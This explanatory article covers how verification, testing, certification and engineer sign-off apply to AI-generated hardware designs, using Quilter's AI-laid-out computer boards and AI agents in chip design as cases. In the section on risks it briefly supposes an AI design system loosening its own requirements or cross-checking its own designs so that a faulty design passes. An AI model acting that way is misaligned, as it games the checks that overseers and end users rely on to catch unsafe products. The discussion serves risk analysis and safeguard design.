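# How hardware engineering checks AI-generated designs, and when those checks could weaken

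## How hardware designs are checked before people rely on them

Hardware engineering is the design of physical things such as circuit boards, chips, aircraft wings, turbine foundations and reactors. Before people rely on these things, engineers calculate how they should behave, build samples and try to break them, and in many fields an outside body has to approve the result. These practices are older than AI, but they now also apply to AI-generated designs, meaning drawings, layouts, circuit descriptions or specifications whose substance an AI system produced, even if a person later edits or signs them. AI that runs inside a finished product, such as the driving software in a car, is a separate subject. The amount of checking depends on the field. An ordinary computer board can be sold without outside approval, while a nuclear reactor needs a regulator's licence.

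Verification means checking that a design meets its written requirements, by calculation, simulation, review or test. Validation means checking that the finished product does what its users need, including needs nobody wrote down, so a product can pass verification and still fail validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook ties verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements and validation to the product's intended purpose in its intended environment.

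### One part, from requirement to production

For example, a metal bracket that holds a motor on a delivery drone might start as a written requirement that the bracket hold the motor for 1,000 flying hours, between −20 and 45 °C, and weigh less than 150 grams. The customer, or the engineer in charge of the whole drone, can stop work at this stage by rejecting a requirement that is vague or can't be tested. A designer or an AI system then draws the bracket, and colleagues who review the drawing can send it back. Next, an analyst calculates the stresses, usually by simulation, and can halt the part before anyone makes it if the results predict a crack after 600 hours.

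Then a workshop builds a prototype, and the machinist may be the first to notice that no tool can reach one of the inside corners. Test engineers shake the prototype, heat it, chill it and load it until it breaks. These are physical tests, which are trials of real hardware under load, heat, vibration, radio interference or use. When a result differs from the expected one, NASA tells its engineers to stop, write a discrepancy report and work out whether the product or the test procedure was at fault. Validation comes when a pilot flies the drone on an ordinary delivery route. If the bracket passes so much vibration to the camera that the pilot cannot read a house number, the design fails validation even though the bracket met every written requirement.

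If the bracket passes all these checks, it needs sign-off, the recorded decision of an authorised person or body to release a design for building or use. The company's chief engineer may give sign-off alone, or a regulator may also have to approve the design. During production, a last group of people can still reject the part. NASA verifies a design once, unless the design changes, but runs a smaller set of acceptance checks on every unit it intends to fly, because a factory can build a sound design badly.

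Those last checks can fail without anyone noticing. In April 2026, an internal audit at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, found that an automated scanner meant to check each Model Y for its weight label had been working inconsistently. *Tesla recalls 14,575 Model Ys over missing weight labels* (Auto123, 2026) reports that the resulting recall covered cars built as far back as November 2024, and that Tesla estimated about 45% of them lacked the label.

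### When the faulty part has already shipped

Those owners had to bring their cars to a service site to get a sticker. For another recall that spring, over a rearview camera fault in about 219,000 cars, Tesla instead sent out a software update, starting on April 11. *Tesla Backup Cameras Repaired Before Recall Announced* (2026) reports that 99.92% of the cars had already been fixed weeks before the recall letters were due to be mailed.

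To fix a faulty bracket or airbag, somebody has to design a replacement, test it, make it in quantity, ship it and fit it by hand. The owner also has to bring the vehicle in, and many don't. According to the *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the major carmakers had dealt with 61% of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarter of each recall. The rate was roughly 80% when the maker could offer a fix within 60 days and roughly 50% when the fix took a year. In the recalls of Takata airbags, where replacement parts ran short, Mercedes-Benz's rate was only 12.2%, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. Age also contributed, since some Takata cars were up to 20 years old and owners of old cars respond less often. Hardware makers cannot count on correcting a mistake after release, so most of the protection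 has to come before it.

### Four defences

That protection comes from physical tests, the cost and length of a development cycle, outside certification, and a named person who signs off on the design and can be held liable.

A physical test is the clearest case of an independent check, which is a check by a person or tool that does not share the designer's assumptions, data or incentives. Even if the designer, the simulation software and the reviewer all use the same wrong stiffness for the aluminium, a test shows how far the real bracket bends. Tests are good at exposing wrong models, wrong materials and interactions nobody calculated, but bad at exposing problems in conditions nobody tried. Testing is the most resource-intensive of the methods NASA lists (the others are analysis, demonstration and inspection), and it yields data only at discrete points, so engineers have to choose the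 points. The drone bracket might pass at both temperature limits and then corrode in sea air after three years. The test plan is also based on the same requirements the designer worked from, so a requirement nobody wrote is likely to be missing from both the plan and the design. Replacing a test with a simulation makes the check less independent, because the simulation can contain the same wrong assumptions as the design.

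The development cycle is a defence against faults because its expense and length give people a reason to look for them early and months in which to do it. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) estimated that if correcting a wrong requirement costs 1 unit while the team is still writing requirements, it costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during building, 21 to 78 during testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. The estimates assume something like a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite, so they are a poor guide to simple products such as phone chargers. A team facing such costs reviews its design thoroughly before building it. But the same costs can discourage honesty when a fault turns up late and the budget has been spent. Brian Neff, an engineer at the test-equipment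 maker Liquid Instruments and a former US Air Force commander, told the trade outlet EEWorld that flight-test teams typically began their work already behind schedule and under pressure to finish. AI makes it cheap to draw a design but does not by itself make the mould, the chip run or the crash test cheap, so this defence should weaken most where those costs fall too.

Certification is a formal finding by a regulator or approved body that a design meets set rules. It brings in people whose pay does not depend on the launch date. It works well for catching known hazards, since the rules are largely based on them, and missing or sloppy evidence, but it is much less effective against hazards the rules do not cover. The certifier usually judges evidence that the manufacturer produced. NASA describes certification as an audit of the body of evidence from verification and other activities. Some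 regulators also let the manufacturer's own staff make findings on the regulator's behalf.

Many products are sold on the manufacturer's own statement that they meet the rules, with no outside approval before sale. This is called self-declaration. Toys, drones, electronics and many other products sold in the European Union must carry the letters CE, but no central body grants the mark, according to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance. The manufacturer affixes it and takes responsibility for it. For some products, typically riskier ones such as medical devices, the law requires an independent organisation called a notified body to assess the product first. For the rest, national authorities may check after the product reaches the market. A manufacturer that subcontracts the design must still make sure the assessment happens, according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment*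 guidance. The same duty presumably applies when an AI system produces the design.

In some fields, the last check is a named engineer who must sign the design and can lose money, a licence or more if it fails. For some signatures, the law also requires "responsible charge", meaning direct control over the work. Liability discourages carelessness and corner-cutting by giving the signer a reason to resist a hurried schedule and ask for another test. However, it cannot help signers see a fault that is beyond their knowledge, or one on page 900 of a document they had a day to read. People who build AI design tools still seem to want a human signer. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026), which describes one such tool, proposes that the human engineer who submits a design should keep ultimate accountability for it.

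### What could go wrong when AI does the designing

In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) bring together the main worries. This perspective paper reports no experiment. They call their considerations theoretical, ask for empirical research to support or refute them, and deliberately take the extreme case of AI systems that design with high autonomy.

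The first worry is undetected errors. As AI systems improve, they make fewer mistakes, so people probably check less, and each remaining mistake is more likely to go unnoticed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny a person's work would get, makes this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of this bias from outside engineering, a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected the wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Reviewing a stress calculation takes much more effort than relabelling an item, but professional engineers with a licence at stake may behave differently from study participants.

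Göpfert and colleagues illustrate unstated requirements with a rain jacket. A system told only to make the jacket more waterproof might coat it in toxic "forever chemicals", which a human designer who thought about health and the environment would avoid. The jacket would pass verification because no requirement mentions toxicity. Only validation, or a reviewer with common sense, would stop it.

They also worry that accountability for errors gets divided among many parties. When a toolmaker, a model provider, a design team and a manager have all contributed to a product, each can blame another, or everyone can blame the computer. Older software had this problem too, but AI systems make it worse because they are more complex and less deterministic, which makes it harder to trace an error to something a user did.

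The safeguards that Göpfert and colleagues propose are mostly good engineering practice applied to a new situation. They say humans should control the overall process and be accountable for supervising it, since people without accountability are more likely to neglect supervision. Engineers should test designs thoroughly, and the people responsible should understand a design well enough to judge its safety. This last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Chip reviewers normally trace a designer's reasoning and compare the result with layouts they know, and *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that both methods fail when an AI system produces a working design that follows no recognisable pattern. Göpfert and colleagues also want design systems to have narrow tasks and restricted permissions. A system must not cross-check its own designs or change the requirements, because loosening the requirements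 could let a bad design pass.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

It matters who does the checking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1 design in 100 has a serious fault, and an independent checker misses 1 fault in 10. Then 1 design in 1,000 is faulty and gets through (1/100 × 1/10). If a test lab then misses 2 in 10 of the faults that reach it, 1 design in 5,000 is faulty and gets through both checks.

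Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if each rate describes the faults that got past every earlier step, which are harder to catch. A checker that relies on the same model, data or habits as the designer makes some of the same mistakes, called shared errors. If such a checker misses 8 faults in 10, then 8 designs in 1,000 get through, even though the company's records still show that both a designer and a checker signed off.

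*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides a rough comparison for the 8 in 10 figure, although it studied AI judges picking the better of two AI-written answers, a task very different from checking hardware. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At 92% accuracy, this means a judge errs on about 8% of all cases, but on about 60% of the cases another judge got wrong.

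Using a checker from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues later found that leading models from different providers shared errors about as much as models from a single provider. Smaller, weaker models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones (a correlation of 0.07), but adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. The three leading models alone reached 93.3%. An independent checker is therefore useful only if it is also accurate, and a physical test can be both independent and accurate.

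Now let AI produce ten times as many designs, with the same number of checkers. If every design waits its turn, the result is a queue and no extra faults. If the company releases everything and checks one design in ten, this happens:

| Invented case | Designs released | Faulty designs | Faulty designs that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent checker, every design checked | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
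| Checker with shared blind spots, every design checked | 1,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Independent checker, one design in ten checked | 10,000 | 100 | 91 |
| Checker with shared blind spots, one design in ten checked | 10,000 | 100 | 98 |

The quality of the checker hardly matters in the bottom two rows, because most designs there are never checked. AI might introduce fewer faults than people do, but with an independent checker, the fault rate would have to fall by a factor of about nine to keep each released design as safe as before.

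In chip design, verification may already take up 80% of the design effort, according to industry figures cited in the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), and that share grows as AI speeds up the rest. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) calls the result a "verification gap" and suggests using fast, approximate checkers to reject most bad designs, so that only the promising ones go through slow, precise simulation. In the EEWorld interview, Neff proposed moving the hours that AI saves on design into verification, and having AI suggest operating conditions and failure scenarios that an engineer might have overlooked. Those suggestions could help, provided the system making them does not overlook the same conditions as the one that designed the part.

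## A computer board laid out by AI in a week

No outsider has to approve an ordinary computer board, so most of the protection comes from the tests its maker chooses to run. In December 2025 Quilter, a start-up in Los Angeles, announced that its AI had laid out two such boards for a computer in a week: a small one for the processor and memory, and a larger baseboard with the sockets for Ethernet, USB and a screen. Together they hold 843 components with 5,141 pins. According to Quilter's *Project Speedrun*, professional designers quoted 428 hours to lay out both boards by hand, whereas Quilter's engineer spent 38.5 hours. Both boards started Linux on the first attempt.

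All these figures come from the company that sells the tool. Outsiders can check some of the account, though, because Quilter's *Design Files* offers downloads of the AI's input, its output, and the final version after people corrected it.

### What people supplied and what the AI did

Circuit board design starts with a schematic, a diagram of which pins connect to which. The next step is layout, which means deciding where each component sits (placement) and drawing the copper tracks that join the pins (routing). Quilter's tool does only the layout.

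The schematic came from NXP, which makes the computer's i.MX 8M Mini processor and publishes a complete reference design for a computer built around it. Quilter's team set out to copy the schematic exactly, although parts shortages forced them to swap some connectors and drop the Wi-Fi module. Quilter (2025) disclosed that the team had also built both boards beforehand from NXP's human-made layout. Those trial boards confirmed that the circuit worked, that the purchased parts were sound and that converting the files between design programs had introduced no errors. The layout was therefore nearly the only remaining possible source of faults in the AI's boards.

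This is a good way to test a layout tool, but it makes the successful first boot hard to compare with ordinary first prototypes. Only about 10% of first board revisions work, according to Quilter research reported by VentureBeat. The other 90% presumably include many boards with a wrong schematic or a wrong part, errors that the trial boards had already ruled out.

People did some of the layout too. They fixed the positions of the connectors, grouped the components into areas of the board, specified the layers and checked how the tool had interpreted the circuit. On the baseboard, the AI then placed just over 500 components and completed 98.4% of the routing in about 27 hours of computing, according to Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025). On the processor board, engineers kept all the component positions from the original design and drew some of the most delicate tracks,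 which lead out from under the main chips. The AI completed 98.7% of the routing in 15 hours, but it needed tracks and gaps as narrow as 2 thousandths of an inch, while the human designers had needed only about 3.2. The AI therefore placed roughly 60% of the computer's components, although the project page describes the whole computer as "placed and routed by Quilter".

The 38.5 hours cover only the cleanup after the AI had finished (12 hours on the baseboard and 26.5 on the processor board). They leave out the preparation and the work of improving the tool. In *How to Use Quilter for AI PCB Design*, Quilter (2025) describes running the processor board every night while the team changed the algorithms, starting from layouts that were 60–70% complete and missing most of the paired high-speed signals. The baseboard is probably the better guide to what a customer could expect, because the team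 added it near the end of the project "just for fun" and it did well without extra effort. Even there, the 12 hours of recorded cleanup can only be compared with a 238-hour quote, because nobody timed a manual layout of the same board.

The "week" is the time from schematic to manufacturing-ready files, according to the press release in I-Connect007's *Quilter Unveils World's First Computer Designed by AI* (2025). Making and assembling the baseboard took another six days, and the processor board took longer.

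Sergiy Nesterenko, Quilter's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the company's AI, which isn't a language model, learns by playing a kind of game. It places a component or draws a track and gets feedback on whether the result meets electromagnetic, thermal and manufacturing constraints. It does not learn from human-made boards, partly because they contain so many errors. It therefore need not repeat human mistakes, but it can only be as good as the physics built into the game.

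The cleanup exposed a gap in that physics. Signals that travel together to a memory chip have to arrive at almost the same moment, so a designer lengthens some tracks to match the others. Quilter's tool did this but ignored the time a signal spends in vias, the plated holes that connect one layer to another. The memory on this board makes 3 billion transfers a second, so each bit lasts about 333 picoseconds. A signal travels about 15 centimetres per nanosecond in a circuit board, so each uncounted millimetre adds a delay of about 7 picoseconds, or 2% of the bit's duration. Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that several tracks missed their targets once the engineers counted the vias, and that fixing them by hand took a significant part of the cleanup.

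The layout had already passed its design-rule check, which looks for faults such as tracks too close together. A timing check that used the same incomplete model would have shared the error and passed the layout too. The engineers caught the problem because they knew something the tool's model left out.

Quilter plans to add via delay to the tool, which should make the next cleanup shorter but may also give engineers less reason to look closely. Many engineers distrust automatic routing, and some even wear T-shirts about it, VentureBeat reports. Tony Fadell, who led development of the iPod and has invested in Quilter, expects them to come to trust it, as programmers did with compilers. If he is right, automation bias will be a bigger problem for later versions of the tool than it was for this one.

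### What a first boot leaves open

The bench session was still a physical test. Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) describes engineers plugging in boards straight from the box, loading Linux over USB and seeing the memory connect at full speed. They then ran a camera, a video output, the network and a graphical desktop at the same time without a reset. Several boards behaved alike. These results are good evidence against short circuits, missing connections, a badly designed power supply and grossly wrong memory routing.

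Quilter's later article, *Building Firmware for an AI-Laid-out Computer* (2026), makes a stronger claim. It describes the computer joining a video call and running the game Doom, and argues that none of this would work if the layout had signal or power problems. That claim goes too far because a memory controller adjusts itself to compensate for small imperfections, as Quilter had noted in December. A board with almost no margin left could therefore run Doom in an engineer's garage but crash in a hot car. The December article was more careful, and listed tests still to do on emissions, heat, signal margins, long-term reliability and variation across a larger batch.

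Radio emissions may matter most here, because they depend heavily on the layout. A track and its return path form a loop that acts as a small antenna, so two boards with the same schematic can give very different results, and little can be inferred about the AI's layout from NXP's experience with its own. A successful boot doesn't show that emissions are low, because a computer can jam a nearby radio and still boot normally. To measure emissions, a lab puts the running board in a chamber that absorbs reflections, rotates it and records the field with an antenna, usually three metres away. The equipment list in a report by the test lab CTI includes such a chamber, a broadband antenna and a separate shielded room for measuring noise that leaves through the power cable. For home equipment, the US limit at three metres is 100 microvolts per metre from 30 to 88 MHz, the lowest frequencies tested.

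Signal margin is how far a signal could degrade before the receiver misread it. Engineers check it by overlaying thousands of received bits on an eye diagram, named for the eye-shaped clear space in the middle. A smaller opening means less margin. Altera's *PCB Design Guidelines* recommends simulating the eye for memory connections before building the board. On the finished board, engineers can measure the eye with a fast oscilloscope, or deliberately shift the timing and voltage until errors appear. *For the First Time, AI Designs a Computer* (Nijhawan, 2026) warns that small layout decisions have disproportionately large effects on the eye at high data rates, and that high-speed designs still need expert review. Nesterenko put the tool's current limits at about 10 gigahertz and 10,000 pins.

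To check for overheating, engineers run the board at full load in an oven set to the highest temperature its users will encounter, with sensors on the hottest chips. A few minutes of testing on an open bench isn't enough, because a closed case traps heat.

Ageing takes years, so labs speed it up. They might heat and cool a board hundreds of times in a test chamber to see whether the solder joints crack. By one common rule of thumb, the damage per cycle grows with the square of the temperature swing, so one swing of 100 °C does as much damage as 25 swings of 20 °C. If a board at home warms and cools by 20 °C each day, 500 cycles of 100 °C in the chamber are equivalent to about 34 years of use. This estimate depends on the rule being accurate and on the joints failing in the same way in the chamber as they would at home.

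Checking for variation between units requires testing many boards. Five working boards can't rule out a very poor design with much confidence, because even if 45% of all boards made to that design were bad, there would still be a 5% chance of drawing five good ones. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of boards are bad, a company needs to test about 300 boards without a failure. The test is simple, but it requires a production batch.

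Quilter also scheduled a public repeat of the power-on for the following March. In *AI‑Designed Computer System*, it promised the same design and process, live and unedited. A repeat like that helps counter any suspicion that the first power-on was staged, but it adds no evidence about the board's emissions or ageing.

### Why no licensed engineer had to sign

In the US, a licensed professional engineer has to seal the drawings for a bridge but didn't have to seal those for Quilter's boards, because state licensing laws contain an "industrial exemption" for engineering that companies do on their own products.

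In California, Quilter's home state, *Business and Professions Code section 6747* exempts manufacturers, mining companies, utilities, research companies and other industrial corporations for work related to their own products, systems or services. The exemption also covers consultants, temporary staff and people hired through outside contracts, but it excludes civil engineering. The section contains nothing about how a company produces its designs, so AI-generated designs presumably qualify on the same terms as others.

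Most American engineers seem to work without a licence. A post on an American Society of Civil Engineers forum, *Unlicensed engineers working for licensure exemption organizations*, estimates that up to 80% practise in exempt settings, including government. Similarly, only 17.8% of people in architecture and engineering jobs held a government licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2024 annual averages*. This percentage is a rough proxy, since it includes architects, and some unlicensed engineers work under a licensed one who takes responsibility.

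The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a body for licensed engineers, wants to end such exemptions. NSPE's *Professional licensing exemptions* counts exemptions of some kind in 53 states and territories, and its *Licensure Exemptions* argues that exempt engineers don't have the same legal and ethical duties to the public. NSPE's members would gain work from the change, but the federal accident investigator, NTSB (2019), has also sought to narrow the exemption. After gas explosions in Massachusetts in 2018, it asked 31 states to remove the exemption for natural gas projects.

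Requiring an engineer's seal on every computer board would be hard to justify. But California's exemption depends on the engineer's employer and the kind of engineering, not on how much harm the product could do. It covers both a battery charger that could start a fire and a test board that never leaves the lab.

### What remains without a signature

Quilter built its computer as a demonstration. To sell it in the US, a company would have to show that it meets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits on radio emissions, through either a supplier's declaration or certification. For a declaration, the company has the product tested, keeps the results and names a responsible party in the US, but files nothing with the FCC. For certification, an accredited lab tests the product and an FCC-recognised body reviews the results before sale. A personal computer can take either route, but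 a radio transmitter needs certification. Including the missing Wi-Fi module would therefore have required an outside review, although companies often buy modules that are already certified.

Many companies pay for an outside lab anyway. Blues, for example, had Nemko (2022), an accredited lab, test a Wi-Fi card against the FCC's rules. Such a report usually covers one sample, so it doesn't show how much units vary.

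For the CE mark in the European Union, the company would assess the board's electromagnetic behaviour itself, compile a technical file, sign a declaration and keep the records for ten years. The rules exempt custom-built evaluation kits that professionals use only in research and development facilities. These kits are close to Quilter's first target market, which VentureBeat describes as test fixtures, evaluation boards and similar hardware. AI layout is therefore starting with the boards that outsiders check least and whose faults do the least harm.

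US federal law mostly doesn't require safety marks such as UL's on consumer electronics, but many retailers do. The lab that issues the mark checks samples for fire and shock hazards and later inspects the factory, but it doesn't check whether the memory has enough margin.

In most US states, a maker can be liable for an injury if its product was defective and caused the harm, even if no one was careless. The EU has had a similar rule since 1985, and its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It also lets a court order the maker to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the maker doesn't comply. A company that can't produce test records for an AI-generated layout will find it hard to defend itself.

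The injured person would probably sue the company that sold the board, not the supplier of the layout tool, because the tool isn't part of the board. The seller could then try to recover the money from the supplier under their contract. But these claims arise only after somebody gets hurt or loses property. If a board merely fails after two years, its owner has a warranty claim at best.

Insurance may also cover less than it used to. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, including one for product liability cover. It's unclear whether "generative AI" would include a layout tool like Quilter's. If it did, the maker would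 have to pay claims itself, which would give it a strong reason to test. But a small maker might go bankrupt, and the injured person might then get nothing.

### A plastic part that nobody assessed

A British accident in March 2025 shows how an unchecked part can get into use where approval requirements are light, though nothing suggests that AI designed the part. A Cozy Mk IV, a small home-built aeroplane, lost all engine power about 500 feet above the ground on the approach to Gloucestershire Airport. The pilot landed short, hit an antenna and escaped with minor injuries, but the aircraft was destroyed. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) found that a 3D-printed plastic elbow in the engine's air intake had softened in the heat and collapsed.

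A previous owner had bought the elbow at an American airshow and had informally checked its heat resistance. He understood from the seller that the plastic would stay hard up to 105 °C. The aircraft's plans called for a glass-fibre elbow whose resin softens at 84 °C, so the printed part seemed safer. When the AAIB tested two samples, they softened at 52.8 °C and 54.0 °C. The printed elbow also lacked the aluminium tube that the plans include to support the end of the elbow.

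An outside approver, the Light Aircraft Association, assessed the new fuel system, which included the elbow. But the owner had left the elbow off the parts list, so the association's engineers didn't know it existed. They approved the system in 2022, after flight tests. It had run for 37 hours by the time of the accident.

Like a successful boot, those 37 hours showed only that the part worked under the conditions during that time. It failed when the conditions changed, possibly because the open airbrake drew hot air over it. Dipping a sample in water at 60 °C would probably have exposed the problem in a minute. The owner's comparison was sensible, but it relied on a seller's figure that he had not tested. An AI system that picked the material from the same data would have made the same mistake.

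### When a new prototype takes two weeks

Fast layout should make tests like that easier to run. A team that gets a board after two weeks instead of three months can measure its emissions while there is still time to change the design. It can also build two versions and compare them, or test a few boards to destruction in the temperature chamber. The test equipment also needs circuit boards, and VentureBeat reports that these often wait in a queue behind the product's boards.

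The same speed weakens the reason to check a design before building it. Suppose a careful review takes a week and prevents a failed prototype one time in five. If replacing a failed prototype takes 11 weeks, which VentureBeat gives as the typical time from schematic to finished boards, the review saves 2.2 weeks on average and is worth doing. If a replacement takes only two weeks, the review saves 0.4 weeks on average, less than the week it takes. A manager in a hurry would skip it and find the faults by testing the finished board.

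That works for a dead power supply, because the board won't start and the team fixes it. But the same review might also have caught a track that radiates too much or a connector that will crack after three winters, and a board with either fault starts normally. Teams still have a financial reason to be careful, because Quilter charges about as much per pin as a human designer and the factory charges its usual rates. The AI mostly saves time, and a team could use some of that time to test the board in an emissions chamber and an oven. If the maker can declare the product compliant on its own, hardly anyone outside the company would know whether the team ran those tests.

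## AI agents and the first run of a new chip

A team that finds a fault in a circuit board can often have a corrected board within weeks. Fixing a chip means buying a new set of masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print the circuit onto silicon layer by layer, and waiting months for new chips. Most chips need no outside approval before sale, although the products that contain them may. The main defence against a faulty chip is therefore the team's own incentive to avoid the expense and delay of a failed first run.

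### From specification to first silicon

A chip project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must run and how much power it can use. Designers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which looks like software but describes how data moves between small storage units called registers at each tick of the chip's clock.

Verification engineers read the same specification and write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulation of the circuit and compares the outputs with the right answers. They also write assertions, statements that must always hold (for example, that two units never write to the same memory cell at once), and use formal tools to try to prove them for every possible input. To decide when to stop, they track coverage, which measures how much of the design's code and how many of a list of situations the tests have exercised.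 Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), less than the 80% sometimes cited in the industry.

Other software then converts the RTL into logic gates and lays them out with their wiring. Sign-off tools check that every signal arrives on time, that neighbouring wires don't interfere with each other and that the factory can print the shapes. Engineers then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Some months later the factory returns the first silicon, and engineers power it up and run real software on it.

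The first run of a new chip is a severe physical test because simulation is so slow. If a simulator gets through 1,000 clock ticks a second, a plausible speed for a large chip, it needs more than 11 days to cover what a chip running at a billion ticks a second does in one second. Faults that need a long or unusual run of events can easily go unnoticed until the real chip exists. If software can't work around such a fault, the team has to correct the design, pay for new masks (only a few, if it is lucky) and wait for the chip to be made again, which engineers call a respin.

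### One respondent in twenty

Siemens EDA, which sells chip design software, and Wilson Research Group have surveyed the industry since 2007. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief verification scientist, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the figure had historically been around 30% before it dropped to 24% and then 14%.

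These figures come from a question about how many spins a project needs between its start and final production, including the first run. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* states that the wording of recurring questions has not changed over the series. A respin might follow a dead chip or a working chip that used too much power. The 5% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of first chips were useless, and it doesn't show how many faulty chips reached customers.

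The 2026 survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, which are chips that customers can rewire by loading a file. In a random sample of 320, a figure of 5% (16 people) would have a margin of error of between two and three percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 14.4%. A change in who answered is harder to rule out. Makers of processors and AI accelerators took part in particularly large numbers, and their chips are among the hardest to get right. If their share has grown since 2024, the success rate could fall even if no kind of project did worse.

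Comparisons with the years before 2024 are even weaker. According to the methodology paper, recruitment switched in 2024 from industry lists to a commercial sample provider that screened people for relevant experience. But Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes that year's sample as a random draw from acquired industry lists. Many people also left some questions unanswered in the 2024 survey, a problem that had largely disappeared by 2026.

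Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins, but respondents also blamed firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Foster warns against picking a single explanation, such as a shortage of engineers, tight schedules or too little automation. He thinks chips have become complex in a different way, because they now contain many processors running software that interacts with everything else, but he says the study does not establish this as the cause.

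Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a chip can fail after passing every check. Each block is correct, coverage is complete, the formal proofs succeed and the software starts in emulation, yet the product fails when its parts interact under real conditions. For example, a power-saving unit might switch off an idle memory while the firmware relies on that memory to keep its contents, even though both follow their own specifications.

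Siemens EDA's survey *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) can't show whether AI has made first runs better or worse. In it, 82.8% of participants report using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% use it broadly across the whole process. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, as well as language models.

### Propose, test, repeat

The three companies that dominate chip design software all now sell AI agents: Synopsys has AgentEngineer, Cadence has ChipStack and Siemens has Fuse. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) describes much the same loop in each. A language model proposes some RTL, a test or a fix, and an established tool, such as Cadence's simulator Xcelium or Siemens' layout checker Calibre, tests it. These tools are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. The agent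 reads the result, changes the proposal and runs the tool again until the check passes or a person steps in.

This arrangement is a safeguard because a persuasive explanation from the model can't change whether a signal arrives on time. It works best on RTL, where a simulation can return a clear pass or fail. In layout, one run of a tool can take days, so trying again is slower. The result is also often a trade-off between speed, power and area, which makes it harder to define what counts as better.

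People still approve the important steps. Anand Thiruvengadam, a product manager at Synopsys, told Tom's Hardware that the crucial checkpoints would stay "human-driven". iTnews Asia's *Agentic AI tackles RTL verification's productivity gap* gives a good reason for this: specifications are incomplete, engineers rely on unwritten assumptions, and deciding when results are good enough takes experience.

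The vendors also rate their agents' autonomy on scales that are hard to compare. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a research survey, rated the most advanced systems at level 3, where AI carries out tasks and a person monitors them. Six months later Cadence claimed level 5 on its own scale, then explained that it meant "bounded Level 5 in one domain".

All the speed gains that Tom's Hardware collected come from the vendors or their customers. These are some of them:

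| Company | Claimed gain | What it covers | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cadence | More than 40 times (five weeks to under a day) | One round of RTL validation | Cadence, about a deployment at Nvidia; who measured it is not stated |
| Synopsys | 2 times, up to 5 in select cases | Specification to verified RTL, against four to six months of a team's work | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times | Time to validated RTL, against its own tools without agents | Synopsys |
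| Siemens | More than 10 times | Measuring the behaviour of standard circuit cells | Siemens |
| Altera | About 10 times "in some areas" | Verification effort | Altera, in Cadence's press release |
| Fujitsu | 10% to 30% | Productivity in writing RTL | Fujitsu, in Synopsys' press release |

The claims cover different tasks and baselines, so they don't show which product is best, and they don't show how many faults the agents missed. Speeding up one step fiftyfold shortens the whole project by much less, because manufacturing takes as long as before. Fujitsu's modest figure is probably a better guide to ordinary work than the "up to" figures, though it covers only writing code.

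Cognichip, a start-up, goes further in combining design and checking. Its chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis, said in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* that "our system is self-verified", so that designers don't need to become verification engineers. This conflicts with the rule Göpfert and colleagues proposed, that an AI system must not cross-check its own designs.

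### Jalapeño, with people at both ends

The best-documented chip made with a lot of help from AI is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first processor for running language models. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with its partner Broadcom and said the two companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. In Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, compared this with an older norm of 18 months to two years.

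The nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team, so roughly seven months of recruitment and early design came before the first RTL. OpenAI also described the nine months as "from design to production", but volume production is not due to build up until 2027.

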